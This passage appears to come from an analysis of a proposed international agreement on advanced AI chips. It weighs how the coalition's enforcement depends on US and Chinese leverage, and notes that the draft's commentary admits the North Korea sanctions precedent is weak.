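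The plan depends on the leverage of the United States and China, which the team expects to be founding members. The team notes that most countries with many advanced chips rely heavily on one or both of them for trade and technology. If either country cheated, the coalition would lose much of that leverage and have to use the rest against one of the world's largest economies. The team offers the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but the commentary on the draft agreement acknowledges that those sanctions failed to stop the country's nuclear programme, and North Korea had far less power to resist than the United States or China would.
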